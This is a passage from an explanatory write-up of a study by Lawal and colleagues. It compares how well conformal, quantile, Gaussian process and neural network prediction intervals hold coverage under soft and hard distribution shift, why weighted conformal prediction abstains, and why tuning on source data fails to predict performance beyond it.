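| NGBoost (boosted trees) | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |
| Quantile random forest | 93% | 92% | 87% | 55% | 26% |
| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 72% | 48% | 25% |
| Quantile neural network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 27% |
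| Conformal, constant width (trees) | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformal, varying width (trees) | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Weighted conformal (trees) | 96% | 95% | 91% | 88% | 36% |

Without a shift, the four conformal methods had coverage close to 95% on every dataset. Under hard shift, coverage for the 11 methods that always give a prediction fell to between 40% and 75%. Coverage averaged 46% where the target lay entirely outside the source and 81% where the relation had changed. Weighted conformal prediction had 88% coverage in the cases where it gave a prediction, which came from only four datasets.

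Soft shift had a smaller effect on average, but most methods lost another 5 to 10 percentage points in their worst subgroup. On three datasets, the subgroups are ranges of the shift variable, so average coverage can be acceptable even when coverage far from the source is poor.

The failures under hard shift follow from how each type of model extrapolates. In one run, tree models had learned that buildings with 25% glazing need 22.8 kWh of heat per square metre, and they predicted the same at 40%, where the true figure was 25.4. Their intervals contained the true value 2% to 4% of the time on this dataset. Conformal calibration didn't help, because it widened the intervals only by the size of the errors on the source data. The network ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5, while the Gaussian process reverted toward its prior and predicted 21.9, with a wider interval.

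Gaussian processes had some of the best coverage, but their intervals could be too wide to be useful. With one kernel, the intervals contained every true value for the naval turbines but were twice as wide as the outcome's full range. The network ensemble's intervals were generally wider where its errors were larger, but not by enough.

These results don't test the drift that Kang and colleagues found, because the datasets have only 4 to 15 features and the networks only two hidden layers. The training sets were also small, with at most 3,000 rows. Lawal and colleagues found no method that was reliably best under hard shift, but with only seven datasets they had little power to detect one.

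### Why the weighted method abstained

Under hard shift, weighted conformal prediction abstained on an average of 85% of cases across the seven datasets, and on 98% across the five where the target lay outside the source.

| Dataset | Soft shift: effective sample size | Soft shift: abstained | Hard shift: effective sample size | Hard shift: abstained | Hard shift: correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
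| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Heating | 12 | 54% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 7 | 76% | 10 | 100% | – |
| Naval turbine | 130 | 0% | 86 | 100% | – |
| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under soft shift, the method abstained where the effective sample size was small. On six datasets where Lawal and colleagues knew the true density ratio, using it instead of an estimate raised the abstention rate from 26% to 28%, so the abstentions weren't due to errors in estimating the ratio.

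Under hard shift, the effective sample size is a poor guide to how often the method abstains. It was 47 for heating, where the method never answered, but 38 for concrete under soft shift, where the method answered 74% of cases. The effective sample size depends only on the calibration data, while abstention also depends on the weight of the new case. A case far outside the source data gets a large weight, which can exceed 5% of the total even when the calibration weights are fairly similar.

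Abstaining is sensible when the source data has no similar cases, but the answers a method does give can still be unreliable. On the concrete data, the method answered about eight cases in each run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value. It did well on the jet engine and air quality sensor data, but the guarantee doesn't apply there, because reweighting the features can't correct for a change in how they relate to the outcome.

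Intervals can also be too narrow without any shift, depending on how the calibration set is chosen. The engine data contain many measurements of each engine. When Lawal and colleagues put measurements from the same engine in both the training and calibration sets, coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. A hospital whose patients visit repeatedly would have the same problem, so it should put all of a patient's visits in the same set.

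### Why tuning on the source didn't help

Lawal and colleagues also asked whether careful tuning makes extrapolation safer. They compared tuned models with default ones, using a score that penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss the true value. The table shows how well an improvement on held-out source data predicted an improvement on the test data.

| Test data | Rank correlation between the improvements | Tuned model beat the default |
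|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under hard shift, tuning was about as likely to hurt as to help, and the effects could be large. Tuning on source data usually selected a non-default kernel for Gaussian processes. For the conformal version, this change reduced coverage from 100% to 54% on the naval turbines and raised it from 25% to 72% on the heating data.

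Two kernels can fit the source almost equally well and still differ greatly beyond it, so an analyst can't use held-out source data to tell which is better there. The earlier result that an analyst can tune a ridge penalty on source data avoids this problem only because it assumes that one linear relation holds everywhere. Weighting the held-out data by the density ratio doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio is infinite where the source has no data. Lawal and colleagues recommend that analysts who expect to extrapolate report results from several kernels or architectures instead of a single tuned model.
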